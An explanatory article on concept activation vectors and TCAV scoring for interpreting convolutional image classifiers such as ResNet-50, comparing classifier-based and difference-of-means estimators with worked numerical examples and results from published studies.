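# Concept activation vectors and non-negative concept activation vectors for explaining convolutional image classifiers

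## How a convolutional classifier represents an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "zebra". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which compute the label in a long series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before it. Training on labeled photographs sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights. People design the training procedure, but nobody decides what an individual weight stands for, and reading the weights would not explain why a photograph got its label.

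Concept activation vectors relate the numbers inside a network to properties that people can name. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) introduced them with the example of testing whether stripes mattered to a network that recognizes zebras. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal et al., 2020) presented a variant that needs no labeled examples of concepts such as stripes. Both methods use the numbers a network produces partway through its computation.

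### From pixels to a feature map

A computer stores a color image as an array with three dimensions: height, width and color channel. In the common 8-bit format, each entry runs from 0 to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments. The network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers at three colors per pixel. It outputs a score for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

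A convolutional layer contains a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three positions high and three wide, that span all the channels of the layer's input. The layer places a filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. It repeats this with the same weights across the whole input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, which are high where the patch resembled the filter's pattern. Each grid is one channel of the layer's output, so "channel" refers to a color only in the input image and to the output of one filter after that. The stack of grids is a feature map, with h by w positions and c channel values at each position.

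Some layers move their filters two positions at a time, which halves the grid's height and width. In ResNet-50, the grid shrinks from 112 by 112 to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 on a side, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 2,048. The last feature map has 49 positions with 2,048 values at each, or 100,352 numbers. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) found that early layers of a CNN detected edges and deeper layers detected increasingly complex patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places this result near the start of modern work on how neural networks work internally.

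Between convolutions the network applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum. Each block of layers in ResNet-50 ends with a ReLU, so the feature map that leaves a block contains no negative numbers, and the non-negative method depends on this. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT* that any architecture with ReLU meets this condition. It holds only for outputs taken after the ReLU, because the sums that go into it can have either sign.

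Each position in a feature map depends on a region of the original image, called its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a rule for calculating its size by working backward from the chosen layer. If a layer's filters are k wide and move s positions at a time, a region r positions wide in the layer's output depends on a region s·r + (k − s) wide in its input. For example, with two layers whose filters are 3 wide and move 1 position at a time, a single output position depends on 3 positions in the second layer's input and 5 in the first's. For all of ResNet-50, the rule gives 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so strictly speaking each of the 49 final positions depends on the entire photograph.

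In practice, pixels in the middle of the region affect a position's values much more than pixels at the edges. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off in a bell curve and that the effective region fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. This justifies the usual practice of treating the top left position as "the top left of the photo". Zhang and colleagues rely on this approximation when they treat the values at each position as a description of one part of the image, though a position over the grass may still carry some information about the animal.

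### From the feature map to a score

ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling and a dense layer. The pooling step takes the mean of each channel over all positions, which turns the 7 by 7 by 2,048 feature map into a list of 2,048 numbers. The dense layer then computes a score for each class by multiplying each mean by a weight for that class, adding up the products and adding a constant.

logit for class k = w_k1·a_1 + w_k2·a_2 + … + w_kc·a_c + b_k

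Here a_j is the mean of channel j, w_kj is its weight for class k, and b_k is the constant for class k. A final softmax function turns these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

Explanation methods usually use a class's logit, its score before softmax, to keep the explanation focused on that class. As Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the softmax probability of "zebra" can rise merely because the score of "horse" fell.

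Pooling and the dense layer are both weighted sums, so applying the class weights at each position and then taking the mean gives the same logit as pooling first. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to split a class score into one contribution per position, and called the result a class activation map. They sum over positions instead of averaging, which changes only the scale. The last feature map is also convenient for concept methods because only these two weighted sums separate it from the logit.

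### Activations as points, concepts as directions

An image's activation at a layer is the list of numbers the layer outputs for it. A list of m numbers fixes a point in an m-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, just as two numbers fix a point on a flat map. Kim and colleagues flatten the feature map into a single list, so a photo at the last feature map of ResNet-50 would be one point with 100,352 coordinates. Zhang and colleagues keep the positions separate, so the same photo becomes 49 points with 2,048 coordinates each. Only a direction in the flattened space can give stripes at the upper left a different weight from stripes at the lower right.

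A direction in this space is a list with the same number of entries as an activation, giving how far to move along each coordinate. Concept methods use the working assumption that a property such as "striped" corresponds to a direction, and that the activations of striped things lie farther along it than those of other things. A concept activation vector is a direction of this kind. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, we take their dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, the dot product is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

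Each channel is also a direction, with a one in its own slot and zeros elsewhere, but mixtures of channels represent concepts better than single channels do. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, report that Fong and colleagues found this when they compared weighted combinations of filters with single filters. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, also found evidence for such directions when they trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer in turn. A linear classifier compares a dot product with a threshold, so where it succeeds, there is a direction that separates the groups. The classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, which Alain and Bengio attributed to the last layer, because it has to separate the classes linearly and so indirectly shapes the layers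 before it. This explains why "zebra" should have a direction near the end of the network, but it is weaker evidence that "striped" has one, because "striped" was never one of the labels.

### Splitting the network in two

All these methods choose a layer l and cut the network there. The part up to the cut turns an image x into its activation f_l(x). The part after the cut, the classifier head, turns the activation into the logit for class k:

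logit for class k = h_{l,k}(f_l(x))

The letter h with subscripts stands for the head, and h alone for the height of the feature map. Zhang and colleagues call the two parts of the model E and C, and Fel and colleagues call them g and h, but the division is the same. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) also divides a model into an encoder and a head, and treats the activation passed between them as a set of concepts, each present or absent. If the split comes after the last feature map of ResNet-50, the head is only pooling and a dense layer. If it comes earlier, the head also includes convolutions and ReLUs.

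The gradient of the logit with respect to the activation describes how the logit responds to small changes in the activation. It has one entry per coordinate, which is the rate at which the logit rises when that coordinate increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The dot product of the gradient with a direction of length one is the rate at which the logit rises when the activation moves in that direction. For example, with a gradient of (2, −1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the rate is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

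A gradient gives the rate of change only near one point. Farther away, the rate may differ or change sign. However, if the head consists only of pooling and a dense layer, the gradient for channel j is w_kj divided by the number of positions, for every image and at every position. Zhang and colleagues chose the last feature map because, with such a head, a concept has one fixed weight for a class. For earlier layers, they have to average weights that vary from input to input.

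### What a pixel heatmap leaves out

An older kind of explanation uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues computed how fast the class logit changes with each pixel value, took the absolute value, kept the largest of the three color values at each pixel and displayed the result as an image. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the logit more than the same change to a dark one. The method needs only one backward pass and no labels beyond those used in training. The class activation map of Zhou and colleagues is also a heatmap, but it is coarser because it is computed from the last feature map and then enlarged to the size of the photo.

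A heatmap for the zebra might highlight the animal's flank, but the flank's stripes, black and white colors, short hair and outline all occupy the same pixels, so the heatmap cannot show which of them mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photo of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but does not show whether their color or shape was decisive. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) notes that heatmaps cannot separate a golf ball's dimples from its round shape. Fel and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that labeled an astronaut on the moon a "shovel". The heatmap marks regions of the picture but does not explain the error. Their own concept method points to "dirt" and "ski pants", which often appear in photos of people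 with shovels. The researchers chose these names by interpreting groups of image crops, but the concepts suggest an explanation that can be checked.

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still start from the difficulty of linking important pixels to meaningful concepts, which they address by drawing heatmaps for individual concept vectors. Heatmaps also may not reliably show even where the important pixels are. Kim and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others in which heatmaps from a network with random weights resembled those from the trained network.

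A heatmap is a local explanation, which covers one prediction for one image. A global explanation covers a whole class or the model in general. Kim and colleagues imagine two cat photos whose heatmaps highlight the ears to different degrees, and ask how important ears are to the class "cat". To answer this from heatmaps, someone would have to look through many of them and form an impression. Their method instead gives a single number for the class. Achtibat and colleagues observe that global explanations, in turn, show which features a model has learned but not which of them decided a particular prediction. Zhang and colleagues use the same set of vectors to give both local and global explanations.

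### Readable and used

A concept can be readable from a layer even if the network's prediction does not depend on it. It is readable if a simple classifier given only the activations could, for example, tell striped images from plain ones. In the two-number example above, the activation lay 2.6 units along the direction and the logit rose at a rate of 0.4. If the gradient were (4, −3), the activation would still lie 2.6 units along the direction, but the rate would be 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so a small change in the concept would not change the logit.

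Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found the same gap in real networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, they tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training chose the label that matched the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%. Among the pictures where it got one or the other right, it went by shape 19.5% of the time. Yet more information about shape could be extracted from the later layers than these choices reflected. The architecture alone doesn't determine this preference, since the same kind of network went by shape 62.2% of the time when it was trained longer and on images with altered colors, blur, noise and less severe cropping.

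A classifier can read a property from a network's activations even if the network has not been trained. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained classifiers on the activations of networks whose weights were still random. The images showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A classifier on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN, could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. With ResNet-50 the figure was around 25%. The pixels carry the information, and passing them through many layers with random weights does not destroy it.

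A classifier that succeeds on a layer's activations is evidence that the layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information. Lee and colleagues attribute this weakness to training the classifier separately from the network, so that it may pick up a correlation the network doesn't use. Fel and colleagues raise a similar concern about concepts found without labels, since groups of image parts that make sense to people may not be what the model relies on. Testing whether the network uses a concept requires involving the head, either through its gradient or by changing the activation and recomputing the logit.

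## How a concept activation vector is learned

The concept directions in a trained network are unlabeled, so Kim and colleagues find the direction for a concept such as "striped" from examples, using two sets of images and a linear classifier.

### From example images to a vector

Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of images that show it. The concept does not have to be one of the network's labels or appear in its training data, and learning the vector does not change the network's weights. The procedure has five steps.

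1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a comparison set, usually random photos. Together they form the probe dataset.
2. Run every image through the network as far as layer l and record its activation f_l(x).
3. Flatten each feature map into a single list of h·w·c numbers.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell the concept images' lists from the others.
5. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept images, and scale it to length one. This vector is the CAV.

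The classifier in step 4 computes v · z + b for an activation z and labels z as the concept when the result is positive. Its boundary is the set of points where the result is zero, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Moving along the boundary doesn't change v · z, so v is perpendicular, or normal, to the boundary. A step in the direction of v raises the classifier's output more than any other step of the same length. The CAV is therefore the classifier's weight vector, rescaled. It leaves out the constant b, which only sets the boundary's position.

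The concept set can be small. For one test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 photos per concept with an image search engine. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) tested different numbers of images on three networks and recommend at least 60 per concept.

The classifier has far more weights than training images. At the last feature map of ResNet-50, for example, it has 100,352 weights and perhaps a hundred images. In a space with that many dimensions, a hyperplane can nearly always separate two small groups of images, whatever they contain. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained classifiers for 148 concepts in ResNet-50, each on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and every classifier sorted all its training images correctly. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen "concept" set will produce a CAV. Success on the training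 images is therefore no evidence that the vector is meaningful. Nor does it determine the vector's direction, because many different hyperplanes separate the same images.

### Comparing related concepts

Concepts that resemble each other tend to have similar vectors. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, whose CAVs are far from perpendicular. Photos of either hair color differ from random photos in many of the same ways, and a classifier trained against random photos can use all of these shared differences.

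To learn a relative CAV, the analyst trains the classifier to separate images of concept C from images of concept D instead of from random photos. The resulting vector leaves out what the two concepts share, and how far an activation lies along it measures whether the image is closer to C or to D. With several related concepts, the analyst trains each one against all the others, so a relative CAV for stripes comes from striped images against a pool of dotted and meshed ones. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including the one on zebras. Such a vector can show that stripes matter more than dots or meshes, but not how much they matter compared with a plain surface.

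An ordinary CAV depends on its comparison set too. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that the choice of non-concept images is rather arbitrary and can strongly change the vector.

### Choosing the layer

A CAV is specific to one layer, which the analyst must choose. Kim and colleagues trained CAVs at many layers of two image classifiers and compared the accuracy of the linear classifiers. Colors were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers.

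Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs for textures during the training of a ResNet-50, after each epoch (one pass through the training images) and at the end of each of the network's four blocks of layers. The early and middle blocks separated textures better than the last one. The concept "wave" ranked first among textures in the first block, second in the next and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top in every block.

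The layer where a concept is easiest to detect may be many steps before the logit. Kim and colleagues regard layers near the logit as having a more direct influence on the prediction, and they report results for several layers side by side. These results can disagree. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, summarize work by Nicolson and colleagues, who found that the directions for one concept were inconsistent from layer to layer. They also found that a CAV can depend on where in the image the concept appears. This is possible because flattening the activations gives each position its own weights.

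### Checking the vector

Researchers usually check the linear classifier by measuring its accuracy on images it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues held out a test set a third the size of the training set. If the two groups of images are the same size, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Low accuracy suggests that a linear classifier cannot find the concept in the layer, though the layer may still contain it in a non-linear form.

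High accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier has learned the concept, because it may have learned something that merely accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this by deliberately building wrong vectors. They first trained an ordinary classifier for a concept such as "horse". They then trained a second classifier whose positive examples were 50 images without horses that the first had mistaken for horse images. The second classifier never received a picture of a horse, so it could only learn things that tend to go with horses. Across the 148 concepts, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy on held-out images and the deliberately wrong ones averaged 74%, so the wrong ones achieved about three quarters of the ordinary classifiers' improvement over guessing.

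The two vectors for a concept were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary CAV's accuracy comes from features that accompany the concept.

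Sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV can reveal a bias in the example photos that accuracy does not show, such as a set of CEOs who all wear suits. Kim and colleagues sorted new pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activation and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, the kind found on suits and ties. When they sorted neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing them.

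They also generated images to match a CAV using a form of "deep dream", which starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to move the activation farther along the vector. The resulting patterns for knitted fabric, corgis and Siberian huskies resembled the concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues are more cautious about such images. They cite one study in which synthetic images helped people little more than natural images that strongly activate the same direction, and another in which CNNs processed synthetic images differently from natural ones. They add that a person who chose the label "horse" is inclined to find horses in whatever the check produces.

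### Several estimators, two main directions

Many boundaries separate the same images, so the concept activation vector depends on how the classifier chooses among them. In the formulas below, z_i is the activation of image i, and t_i is +1 if the image shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't. n is the number of images, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

**Support vector machine (SVM).** According to Wenkmann and Garreau, this is the default in the original TCAV code. It looks for the v and b that minimize

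(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − t_i(v · z_i + b)) + λ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. An image adds nothing to the sum once it lies far enough on its correct side. The empty strip between the groups has width 2/‖v‖, so a short v means a wide strip. If the groups are separable and the penalty is light, the solution is the maximum-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest images on both sides.

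**Logistic regression.** This turns the classifier's output into a probability,

P(concept | z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · z + b))

and chooses v and b to make the actual labels as probable as possible. When the groups are perfectly separable, a longer v always fits better, so without a penalty there is no finite solution. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore keep only the direction of v. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, brings that direction toward the maximum-margin one. Adam, a popular variant with adaptive step sizes, leads to a considerably different vector from the same formula and data.

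**Ridge regression.** This fits the labels as if they were measurements, by minimizing

Σ (t_i − v · z_i − b)² + λ‖v‖²

Lasso regression replaces the squared length with the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero.

**Difference of means.** Here there is no classifier to train. With m_C as the mean activation of the concept images and m_N as that of the others,

v = m_C − m_N

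Wenkmann and Garreau trace this estimator to 2019 work by Martin. Recent methods also use it, including that of Elisha and colleagues, who cite Martin and Weller's finding that the estimator is more robust to perturbations than an SVM.

**FastCAV.** Schmalwasser and colleagues subtract the mean of all the images from the mean of the concept images:

v = m_C − m_all

If there are n_C concept images and n_N other images, the FastCAV vector equals n_N/(n_C + n_N) times the difference of means. Scaling the vector to length one removes this factor, so FastCAV and the difference of means give the same CAV, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues pointed out.

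**PatternCAV.** Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reverse the regression. The classifiers predict the label from the activation, whereas PatternCAV predicts the activation from the label, by minimizing

Σ ‖z_i − t_i v − b‖²

where b is now a vector. Each coordinate j has its own solution, v_j = cov(z_j, t) / var(t), the covariance of that coordinate with the label divided by the label's variance. If the labels are 1 and 0 and a share p of the images shows the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' means, and the variance is p(1 − p). The quotient is the difference of means again.

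The main choice is between a classifier's weights, which are normal to its decision boundary, and the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues borrow terms from brain imaging and call the weights a "filter", which extracts a signal from the data, and the difference of means a "pattern", which describes how the signal appears in the data.

The difference of means is much faster to compute because it takes one pass over the activations, while an SVM trained by gradient descent needs many. In tests on networks from Inception-v3 to large vision transformers, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average speedup of 46.4 times and a maximum of 63.6 times. For RegNetY, whose layers had almost 1.9 million activations on average, the SVM computations across all layers exceeded the study's four-day limit.

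They also give conditions under which the two directions coincide. One is that both groups scatter around their means in the same way and equally in every direction. The other is that nearly all images are support vectors, the images that determine the SVM's boundary. The second condition roughly holds in ResNet-50's last block, where 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones were support vectors. The first is a strong assumption, and the two vectors measured in that block had a cosine similarity of only 0.775, an angle of about 39 degrees. Both methods classified 98% of held-out images correctly there, so accuracy can't be used to choose between the vectors.

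### A worked example with six images

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, a_1 and a_2. Three images without the concept have activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and three images with it have activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each activation in the second group equals one in the first plus (1, 0), so adding the concept moves an activation by (1, 0).

The images also differ in something else, such as brightness, which moves an activation along (1, 1). Pahde and colleagues use the term "distractor" for anything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept label. Both groups contain this distractor in amounts of 0, 1 and 2.

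The non-concept points lie on the line a_1 − a_2 = 0 and the concept points on the parallel line a_1 − a_2 = 1. The maximum-margin boundary runs halfway between them, and its normal has direction (1, −1). The mean of the non-concept points is (1, 1) and the mean of the concept points is (2, 1), so the difference of means is (1, 0).

Suppose the logit for some class is a_1 + a_2. Adding the concept to any image raises this logit by 1, and so does a step along (1, 0). A step along the classifier's vector, (1, −1), changes it by 1 − 1 = 0, so an analyst using that vector would wrongly conclude that the concept has no influence on the class.

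The classifier is correct. It has to recover the concept from coordinates that also contain brightness. The first coordinate is the concept plus brightness and the second is brightness alone, so subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly the concept. The weight of −1 on a_2 cancels the brightness distractor and does not mean that the concept lowers a_2.

However, moving along (1, −1) lowers a_2. This step equals 2·(1, 0) − 1·(1, 1), so it adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of brightness. The added concept raises the logit by 2 and the lost brightness lowers it by 2, so the logit does not change. The error differs for other logits. If the logit is a_1 + 2a_2, one unit of the concept still raises it by 1, but a step along (1, −1) lowers it by 1. If the logit is a_2 alone, the concept has no effect, but the classifier's vector indicates a negative effect.

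Ridge regression connects the two answers. For these six points, its solution with penalty λ points along (4 + λ, −4). Without a penalty, this is the direction (1, −1). With λ = 4 it is (2, −1), and as λ grows it approaches (1, 0), the direction of the difference of means. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues derive more generally that ridge regression with a strong penalty gives approximately the difference of means. Analysts usually choose λ for accuracy, but it also changes what the vector measures.

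The difference of means works here because brightness is balanced between the groups. Suppose the concept images were brighter by one unit on average, with activations (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). The difference of means would then be (2, 1), the concept plus one unit of brightness, and a step along it would raise the logit a_1 + a_2 by 3 instead of 1. Averaging removes a distractor only if it is unrelated to the label, so it does not remove the accompanying features that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found in ordinary probe datasets, such as the fields and fences that appear with horses.

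### How far the directions diverge in practice

Pahde and colleagues first studied the problem with simulated two-dimensional activations. The concept again moved them along (1, 0). Each coordinate had independent noise with variance σ², and a shared distractor ran at an adjustable angle τ to the second axis. They proved that, among vectors with 1 as the first entry, the one along which the data vary least has the second entry

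−sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

and that logistic regression and SVMs tend to favor it over the true direction (1, 0). At 45 degrees, with almost no independent noise, the entry is −1, as in the six-image example. With σ² = 1 it is −1/3. The difference of means stayed at (1, 0) on average for every angle.

Pahde and colleagues also showed that a classifier's weights change in the wrong direction when a coordinate is rescaled. If the coordinate's values become ten times larger, so do the concept's effect on it and the matching entry of the difference of means. But the logistic regression weight becomes ten times smaller, because a smaller weight on the larger values produces the same output. Scaling the coordinates beforehand reduces the problem, but they report that people who train CAVs commonly skip this step.

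To measure a concept's true effect on the activations of real networks, they used three datasets in which they could produce the same image with and without the concept. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone age dataset. For the third dataset, they used FunnyBirds, a program that draws artificial birds, to create ten classes. Each class was defined by one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all other parts were random. They could then compare the activations for the two versions of each image.

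The difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's normal was in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older CNN, and for all three datasets. As expected, the SVM separated the two groups better. The first result follows partly from how the "true direction" is defined, as a difference between activations with and without the concept. Tests of the vectors in use are more informative.

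One such test used the bird classes. A network can recognize these birds only by the defining part, so every correct measurement should find that the part matters. Pahde and colleagues computed the TCAV score, the share of a class's images whose logit rises along the CAV, and measured its distance from the neutral value of 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. With PatternCAV, the average distance over the ten classes reached this maximum in both VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while vectors from classifiers fell short. For some wing concepts in VGG16, noise from irrelevant parts of the image even outweighed the wing and made the measured influence negative. In ResNet-18, every estimator reached the maximum.

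In another test, they used the vectors to make networks ignore the timestamps and the added brightness. They trained each network further with a penalty on the squared rate at which its output changed along the CAV. If the CAV represents the artifact correctly, this training should improve accuracy on test images that all contain the artifact. The table gives this accuracy.

| Network | Artifact | Before correction | Best of four classifier CAVs | PatternCAV |
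|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 | Brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| ResNet-18 | Timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% |

PatternCAV did best in five of the six cases, by a wide margin for the timestamp in VGG16. The exception was brightness in ResNet-18, where Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals correlate with the artifact's direction. The correction also reduced performance in some networks. On images without the timestamp, ResNet-18 fell from 84% to 76% with PatternCAV but stayed at 82% or more with the classifier vectors.

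The choice of estimator does not always change the conclusion. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated an experiment by Kim and colleagues on GoogLeNet, another CNN, with both kinds of vector. For the class "ladybug", polka dots and stripes scored higher than zigzags with both, especially in later layers. The FastCAV scores also varied less between repetitions in most cases. Pahde and colleagues' results show that the divergence can be large, but they come from a few networks with mostly artificial concepts, so they do not show how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

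### Detecting a concept

A classifier's normal is still the right direction for detecting whether an image contains a concept, because it cancels the distractor. In the six-image example, a_1 − a_2 classifies all six images correctly. Along the difference of means, the non-concept images lie at 0, 1 and 2 and the concept images at 1, 2 and 3, so no threshold classifies more than four of the six correctly.

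Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier vectors for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which train a new classifier on each image's positions along many CAVs. The new classifier can compensate for CAVs that deviate from the true concept directions, but it needs the concepts to be well separated.

When examples are few, neither kind of vector is always better for detection. Across the networks and layers that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, FastCAV was more accurate on held-out images in 43.6% of cases, the SVM was more accurate in 36.9%, and they tied in the rest. The gap was occasionally large. In one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM reached 95% accuracy for a concept, while FastCAV reached 55%, barely above guessing. Both kinds of vector are still used for detection. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept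 either a linear classifier or a projection onto the difference of means for reading a concept from an activation.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) also note in *α-TCAV* that whether a layer encodes a concept is a separate question from whether the prediction uses it. The six-image example gives a reason to use the classifier's normal for the first question and the difference of means for the second, provided that the comparison images match the concept images in everything except the concept.

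## How a concept's influence on a class is scored

A concept activation vector gives the direction in which a layer represents a concept, but its calculation doesn't involve a class. Kim and colleagues test whether the concept affects a class, such as "zebra", with a procedure they call Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). For each of many zebra photos, they check whether the class's logit rises when the image's activation moves slightly along the vector, and they report how often it does.

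### Concept sensitivity

For an image x, a layer l, a class k and a CAV v of length one, the concept sensitivity is

D(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + εv) − h_{l,k}(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) · v

The fraction is the change in the logit divided by the distance the activation moves. As that distance shrinks to zero, the fraction approaches the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. Software computes the gradient with one backward pass through the head and then takes the dot product, without moving the activation. The result is a single number for the whole image and one concept.

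Because v has length one, D(x) equals the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the CAV. The sign of D(x) therefore depends only on the angle, as Li points out in *Detecting Concepts*. D(x) is positive if the angle is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more.

The sign can differ from image to image when the head contains ReLUs. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, the CAV is (0.6, −0.8), and the logit is

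2·max(0, a_1 − 1) + a_2

For an image with a_1 above 1, the gradient is (2, 1), so D(x) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. For an image with a_1 below 1, the ReLU outputs zero, the gradient is (0, 1) and D(x) = −0.8. The same small step therefore raises the logit for the first image and lowers it for the second.

The size of D(x) also depends on the scale of the layer's activations. If they were ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, the network would make the same predictions, but D(x) would be a tenth as large. A sensitivity of 2 in one layer and 0.5 in another therefore does not mean that the concept matters four times as much in the first.

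### The TCAV score

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with positive concept sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of class-k images with D(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

In the example above, five images with a_1 values of 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 would give a score of 4/5 = 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a score near 1 as a sign that the concept shifts classification toward the class, a score near 0 as a strong negative effect, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect.

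A score of 0.8 for stripes means that a tiny step along the CAV would raise the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra photos. It does not measure how many of the photos contain stripes or how much of the prediction stripes account for. A photo with no visible stripes can have a positive D(x), because D(x) depends on how the head would respond to more of the concept, not on how much is already there.

Kim and colleagues compute the score on the images labeled with the class, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. An analyst can also measure the sensitivity of the class's logit to the concept on other images. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) computes the sensitivity of the melanoma logit on 166 melanomas and on 166 benign images.

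### Consistency and size

If concept A has D = 0.01 on each of ten images, and concept B has D = 5 on nine of them and −0.1 on the tenth, then A has a TCAV score of 1.0 and B has a score of 0.9. Ranking the concepts by TCAV score would put A first, even though the average sensitivity is 0.01 for A and 4.49 for B, which means a step along B raises the logit about 450 times as much on average.

The score measures how consistently a concept raises the logit, but not by how much. Kim and colleagues state that it uses only the sign of D(x) and that a different measure could include the size. Counting signs keeps the score between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to read, and prevents one image with a very large gradient from dominating it.

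Schnoor and colleagues criticize how the score treats values of D(x) at and near zero. An image with D(x) = 0 counts the same as one with a negative D(x), so a concept that never affects the logit gets a score of 0, as does one that always lowers it. A change in D(x) from −0.001 to 0.001 is also enough for an image to count as positive, so they propose a smoothed score.

Some software reports a second number for the size of the effect. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of a PyTorch library, defines a magnitude score as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of all the absolute values. This is 0.1/0.1 = 1 for concept A and 45/45.1 = 0.998 for concept B. Concept A still scores higher because dividing by the total removes the size of the effect. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the same library, prints magnitudes such as 1.75 and −1.75, which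 are outside this formula's range of 0 to 1. A plain average of D(x) would separate the two concepts, but only within one layer.

### Scores at the last feature map

If only average pooling and a dense layer follow the chosen layer, a single CAV's score can only be 0 or 1. With such a head, the gradient's entry for channel j is the class weight w_kj divided by the number of positions, h·w, whatever the image. The sensitivity is therefore

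D(x) = (1/(h·w)) Σ_p Σ_j w_kj · v_pj

where v_pj is the CAV's entry for position p and channel j. The formula contains no activation, so D(x) is the same for every image. If it is positive, all the images count and the score is 1. If it is negative, none do and the score is 0. (If it is exactly zero, the score is also 0.)

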